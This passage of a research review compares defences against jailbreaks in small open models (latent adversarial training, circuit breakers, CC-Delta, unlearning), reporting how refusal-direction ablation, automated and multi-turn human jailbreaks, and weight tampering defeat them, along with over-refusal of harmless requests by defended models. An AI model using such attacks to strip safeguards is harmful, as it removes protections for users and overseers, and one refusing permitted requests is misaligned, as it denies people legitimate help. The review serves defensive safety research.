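Labunets traces the concentration to the first word of the refusals in the training data. At the last layer, the gradient for a refusal that begins with token r is

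g = (average output vector of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities) − w_r

Here w_r is the output vector of token r, which the model uses to compute that token's score. Training moves activations against the gradient, and so towards w_r. If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes the activations for every harmful prompt in the same direction.

Labunets proves a rule for the stable rank of the targets. The targets form a table with one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary, with a 1 marking each refusal's first token and 0 elsewhere. The table's stable rank is 1 divided by the fraction of refusals that start with the most common first token. It is 1 if all refusals start with the same token, 2 if half of them do, and 16 if 16 first tokens are equally common. The gradients and activations need not follow this rule exactly, because they also depend on the model's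 predictions and layers.

The experiments used OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers. One small training step towards a refusal moved the average activation roughly along the refusal direction. A step towards random English words or towards a harmful answer moved it the opposite way. On sets of 60 requests, the differences between harmful requests and the harmless average had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3.

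Labunets then fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions that it would normally answer. Each copy learned refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. To compare the copies fairly, Labunets tested each one at the first point in training where it refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had higher stable ranks and lost fewer refusals when Labunets removed one direction. In two runs followed throughout training, the largest drop in the refusal rate was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16.

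These are small tests on one model, and the same prompts were used both to find the refusal direction and to measure its effect. Labunets removed only one direction at a time, so the copies with higher stable ranks might still fail if several were removed at once.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) reports a larger effect from training on longer refusals. Removing the refusal direction ("abliteration") lowered refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points in the original models, but by at most 9.1 points in the models trained on longer refusals. However, none of the models trained this way stayed fully coherent after the removal, and they lost more of their general ability than the original models did. Refusal had apparently become harder to separate from the models' other behaviour.

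Neither study used adversarial training, but the argument may apply to it. CAT trains a model towards one fixed sentence, and R2D2, as Mazeika and colleagues designed it, also uses a fixed refusal. If Labunets is right, both should concentrate refusal, and varying the wording would be easy to test.

### Is a concentrated encoding a weakness?

Concentrating refusal in one direction makes a model easier to break by ablation, but not necessarily with text. Suppose a model refuses whenever at least one of its refusal components is above 1. Version A has a single component of 5.66, and version B has two components of 4, so their refusal vectors have the same length. Removing one direction stops version A from refusing but not version B. However, version A is slightly harder to break for an adversary that can only perturb the refusal vector by a limited amount, because the perturbation must have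 a length of 5.66 − 1 = 4.66, compared with √(3² + 3²) = 4.24 for version B.

This toy model fits the earlier results, in which LAT resisted text jailbreaks well but ablation poorly. LAT trains against limited perturbations, so it may mainly strengthen the directions that refusal already uses. Testing this would require measuring a LAT model's refusal component during a text jailbreak, which none of these studies did. They also measured refusal rather than the mechanisms that produce harmful answers, so they cannot settle whether LAT removes those mechanisms.

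Coalson and Hong measured how much jailbreaks weaken refusal directions under their own method, which trains a model to refuse without any of the directions found so far. In ordinary models, six text jailbreaks weakened the refusal direction by up to 83%. In their Llama-3 model, GCG weakened each of the first five directions by only 10% to 15%. PAIR and AutoDAN weakened the first two by 53% to 58%, but the next three by only 25% to 45%. No jailbreak suppressed all five, which supports the idea that spreading refusal across several directions can also help against text jailbreaks. The last five directions were almost inactive on every prompt, so it is unclear how the later rounds of training changed refusal.

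The number of directions matters less than whether each can produce refusals without the others. Coalson and Hong tested their full method and a simpler version that removes only the newest direction in each round. Both gave Llama-3 five directions that could each make it refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests, but only the model trained with the full method could still refuse without them. Stable rank cannot show this difference because it measures how activations vary, not which directions can produce a refusal on their own.

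Spreading refusal across layers does not guarantee robustness either. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, 2026) trained three base models with 8 or 9 billion weights to refuse, using either ordinary examples, examples with written-out safety reasoning, or ORPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. In Llama-3.1 8B, training with reasoning made the separation between harmful and harmless requests grow gradually through the layers, while with the other two methods it peaked in the middle. The model trained with ORPO was still the most robust, with 21.8% of adversarial prompts succeeding, compared with 45.3% after training with reasoning. ORPO used a different mix of training data, which may account for part of its lead.

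## Do the robustness gains hold in independent tests and other settings?

Independent groups also found that latent adversarial training (LAT) makes models much harder to jailbreak with automated attacks. Its side effects ranged from almost none in one model to a near-total loss of the ability to follow instructions in another. LAT protected models far less against people who could hold a conversation with them and against attackers who could retrain them.

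### Circuit breakers

Most of these tests compare LAT with circuit breakers, a defence that needs no adversary. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a LoRA that changes a model's activations on harmful answers and keeps the others as they were. The loss has one part for each:

on harmful answers: max(0, cosine similarity of h and h₀)

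on ordinary conversations and refusals: ‖h − h₀‖

h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ the activation in the original. Suppose h₀ = (3, 4, 0) at one token of a harmful answer. Before training, h equals h₀, so the loss is 1. If h moves to (4, 3, 0), the loss is 0.96, and if it moves to (0, 0, 5), the loss is 0. A negative cosine similarity also gives a loss of 0, so this loss stops pushing h away from h₀ once the two are perpendicular. At the start of training, only the harmful part of the loss has any weight. Its weight then falls by half while the weight of the other part rises, until the two are equal.

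LAT trains a model to refuse while under attack. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's output when it starts a harmful answer, whatever the prompt, often producing gibberish. On Llama-3 8B, it cut the average success rate over nine attacks and plain requests from 38.1% to 3.8%. On Mistral 7B, the average fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for R2D2. MT-Bench scores fell by at most 0.07 out of 10 with circuit breakers and by 1.6 with R2D2.

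### LAT retrained on four models

Assogba and colleagues trained both defences themselves to compare them with their own, CC-Delta. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers called features (about 65,000 in the smallest autoencoder they used), nearly all of them zero for any one token. The researchers ran the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak wrapped around them, and found the features that shifted consistently on the tokens of the request. When the chat model runs, CC-Delta moves those features back by their average shift, multiplied by a chosen strength. For a fixed strength and set of features, this is equivalent to adding a fixed vector to the activation, so CC-Delta is another way to compute a steering vector.

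The test used 404 harmful requests with 12 fixed jailbreaks each. "Safety" is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Fluency is a language model's rating of the replies. Utility is the average of the last three columns. The table lists CC-Delta at the strongest setting that lowered none of those three columns by more than ten points.

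| Model | Defence | Safety | Utility | IFEval | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | None | 53.9 | 74.2 | 65.7 | 56.8 | 100.0 |
| | LAT | 91.3 | 65.5 | 44.6 | 56.7 | 95.2 |
| | Circuit breakers | 83.2 | 34.6 | 46.3 | 56.5 | 0.9 |
| | CC-Delta | 63.3 | 70.7 | 56.4 | 55.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B | None | 56.2 | 84.4 | 81.1 | 72.3 | 100.0 |
| | LAT | 99.3 | 60.8 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 86.1 |
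| | Circuit breakers | 87.4 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 72.0 | 3.3 |
| | CC-Delta | 70.5 | 80.5 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | None | 67.5 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 68.2 | 99.8 |
| | LAT | 99.8 | 35.9 | 17.4 | 58.7 | 31.6 |
| | Circuit breakers | 74.3 | 84.4 | 85.3 | 68.4 | 99.4 |
| | CC-Delta | 74.1 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 67.4 | 95.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 53.3 | 84.7 | 80.2 | 74.3 | 99.8 |
| | LAT | 79.5 | 83.1 | 76.5 | 72.7 | 100.0 |
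| | Circuit breakers | 86.2 | 50.7 | 77.0 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| | CC-Delta | 70.4 | 79.5 | 72.8 | 73.7 | 92.0 |

LAT raised safety on all four models, from an average of 57.7 to 92.5. On Qwen it also stayed within the ten-point limit and beat CC-Delta on both safety and utility. On the other three models it was much safer than CC-Delta but lost 21 to 67 points on IFEval.

Assogba and colleagues conclude that CC-Delta matches LAT's safety on Llama while keeping much more utility. They base this on results at intermediate strengths, which the paper shows only in a graph. At full strength, CC-Delta scored 99.3 for safety and 31.2 for utility, slightly below LAT on both.

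Some of the damage may come from the training recipe. The LAT objective in the paper trains the model towards refusals and away from harmful answers, but it has no term for ordinary conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that training was hard to keep stable without such a term. Assogba and colleagues also report a single set of LAT settings for all four models, but adjusted the circuit-breaker settings to the model.

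The utility scores unfairly penalise circuit breakers because they include the fluency of replies to harmful requests, where a model with working circuit breakers is supposed to produce gibberish. When fluency is excluded, circuit breakers beat LAT on Qwen on all three remaining measures. However, they lowered Gemma-2 9B's IFEval score by 46 points and barely changed Llama's behaviour. LAT's low fluency on Llama is more concerning than low fluency from circuit breakers, since a refusal ought to be fluent.

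The researchers also screened the prompts with OpenAI's moderation service, without changing the models. Safety rose to between 78.9 and 84.3, about the level LAT reached on Qwen. The utility scores could not show whether the service also blocked harmless prompts.

### Human testers

Automated attacks usually send only one message. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, paid experienced testers to hold conversations with four defended versions of Llama-3 8B. Up to three testers, each with 30 minutes, worked on each of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. A jailbreak counted only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged it successful.

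The automated column gives the share of requests on which at least one of six attacks succeeded. DeRTa trains a model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. Its automated figure comes from its developers.

| Defence | Automated attacks (%) | Human testers (%) | Average time for a human success (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
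| Circuit breakers | 8.3 | 51.7 | 13.9 |
| LAT | 10.0 | 75.4 | 17.3 |
| DeRTa | 68.3 | 87.9 | 12.6 |
| Cygnet | 0.0 | 70.4 | 16.5 |

LAT and circuit breakers performed almost equally against automated attacks but differed by 24 points against human attackers. Successful attacks on LAT took the longest on average. Across all four defences, about 92% of successful conversations needed more than one message. Li, Han and colleagues suggest the defences fail here because developers train them mostly on short, single-message exchanges.

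The experiment has no human results for the undefended Llama-3, so it cannot show how much LAT hindered the testers. One tester thought the LAT model was only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama-3, while another called it stronger than most models they had worked with. A tester also reported that the LAT model sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after refusing a harmful one.

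The human and automated figures also measure different things, because the human testers could send several messages, had more time and had no access to the model's weights. The 75.4% is conservative in one respect, because the researchers did not count the LAT jailbreaks, about 11%, that human reviewers had accepted but GPT-4o rejected.

### Attackers who can change the model

Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it again. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well unlearning survives this. They used eight methods to make Llama-3 8B forget the biology knowledge that WMDP measures, then attacked the resulting models with text and by tampering with their weights or activations. Three of the researchers, including Stephen Casper, had also worked on targeted LAT.

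| Llama-3 8B | Biology (%) | After the best text attack (%) | After the best tampering attack (%) | MMLU (%) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 0.84 |
| RMU + LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 | 0.73 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 0.96 |

The unlearning score is

(biology accuracy lost − general ability lost) / (original biology accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

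General ability is a weighted average of MMLU, AGIEval and MT-Bench, with half the weight on MT-Bench. RMU with LAT scored 38 points lower on biology and 5 points lower on general ability, which gives (0.38 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.73.

Adding LAT to RMU made the unlearning worse on every biology measure. In Sheshadri and colleagues' earlier test on Zephyr 7B, LAT had lowered the RMU model's accuracy to the level of guessing and left less knowledge to relearn. The newer test lists the same settings for RMU with and without LAT, including the layers trained, so LAT may have needed different settings. Still, the newer test involved people who helped develop targeted LAT and had little reason to understate its benefits, which makes the negative result more credible.

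Fine-tuning for 16 steps or fewer undid the unlearning for every method that kept the model useful, restoring over 30 points of biology accuracy in each case. Only TAR mostly resisted, but it had left the model barely fluent. In a parallel refusal experiment, tampering succeeded against all the safety-trained versions of Llama-3 8B, including the LAT model.

The same study gives some support to an assumption behind LAT, that attacks on activations can stand in for attacks on text. Across 65 unlearned models, those more vulnerable to perturbed activations also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. The link was weaker for a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, and the nine refusal models tested were too few to show a reliable one.

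*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) combined LAT with circuit breakers on models with 6.9 billion weights. The combination performed about as well overall as circuit breakers alone, though it resisted some text attacks better. Removing documents containing dangerous biology information from the original training data worked far better against tampering. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Filtering could not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in its prompt, but circuit breakers helped with this. No defence in the study withstood an attacker who combined further training with information in the prompt.

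### Why the scores differ

Three groups appear to have tested the same released LAT version of Llama-3 8B, with quite different results.

| Group | Judge | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | StrongREJECT | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Li, Han and colleagues | GPT-4o, then a person | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Yu and colleagues | Average of three judges | 9.1 | 20.7 |

The groups also used different requests and attack settings. Their results still differ when each model is compared with its undefended original. LAT cut PAIR's success rate by 63% in Sheshadri and colleagues' test and by 31% in Yu and colleagues', and it cut GCG's by 95% and 66%, respectively.

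How successes are counted matters as much as the judge. Fu and Wang send each jailbreak to the model five times and average the results, so one success in five tries counts as 20%. It would count as 100% in a test where a single success is enough. Combining attacks also raises the measured rate. No single automated attack in Li, Han and colleagues' test succeeded on more than 5.8% of requests against LAT, but together they succeeded on 10.0%. A StrongREJECT average also differs from a success rate because the grader gives partial credit. A safety score of 79.5 could mean full answers to 20.5% of the harmful requests or half-useful answers to 41%.

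Attacks that adapt to the model are much more effective than fixed prompts. In Assogba and colleagues' experiments, the undefended models' safety scores were 53 to 68 against fixed jailbreaks but 17 to 22 against PAIR, which rewrites its prompt up to 20 times. CC-Delta under the ten-point limit raised the scores against PAIR only to between 25 and 36. The paper lists no PAIR scores for LAT.

Over-refusal is easy to miss with ordinary ability tests. Chen and colleagues found that circuit breakers and LAT both made models refuse far more harmless requests. Yet on Llama-3 8B, accuracy on the GSM8K maths test fell only from 78.3% to 76.7% with circuit breakers and 76.0% with LAT.

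### Paraphrases and preferences

Adversarial training on activations can also serve purposes other than safety, such as helping models that answer a question well in one wording but badly in another. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, treat a paraphrase as a shift in the embeddings. Their inner loop learns a perturbation that makes the model do worse, with a penalty for changing the meaning, and their outer loop trains the model on the perturbed inputs. The worst-case win rate, which scores the model on the wordings it handles worst, rose by 0.5 to 4 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The gain is modest, but the method doesn't require searching through rewordings when the model is in use.

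Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, use a different kind of adversary. Preference training such as DPO also keeps the model close to a reference model. It normally measures closeness by the probabilities of tokens, although two sentences can share most of their tokens and differ in meaning. Their method, GANPO, measures closeness at the last layer:

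loss = preference loss + λ × (difference between the two models' activations)

The adversary is a pair of small classifiers, one for preferred replies and one for rejected ones, which learn to tell the activations of the model in training from those of the reference model. Each classifier scores activations and compares the scores. If a reference activation scores 2 and the average for the model in training is 0, the classifier estimates a probability of σ(2) = 0.88 that the activation came from the reference. As the two models' activations become more alike, the scores converge and the probability approaches 0.5. The model in training learns to make its activations resemble the reference model's while it also learns the preferences.

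GANPO is related to LAT but is not a form of it, because it does not perturb the activations or set a size limit. Jiang and colleagues report consistent gains on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, and more stable results when the model chooses words more randomly. These gains are in the quality of replies and provide little evidence about resistance to jailbreaks.

### Use in deployed models

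Gray Swan AI's Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 8B with a related defence, was available to outside users through the company's interface in 2024. Zou and colleagues reported that no text attack in their tests succeeded against it. Their only successful attack perturbed the input embeddings, which users of the interface cannot do, and it worked on 7.9% of requests. Human testers later succeeded on 70.4% of requests through the interface.

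Cygnet's defence relies on circuit breakers, so its record is not direct evidence about LAT. The LAT models in the tests above are research versions of open-weight models with about 9 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Their developers also tested them without the separate filters and monitoring that a company can run alongside a model it hosts.
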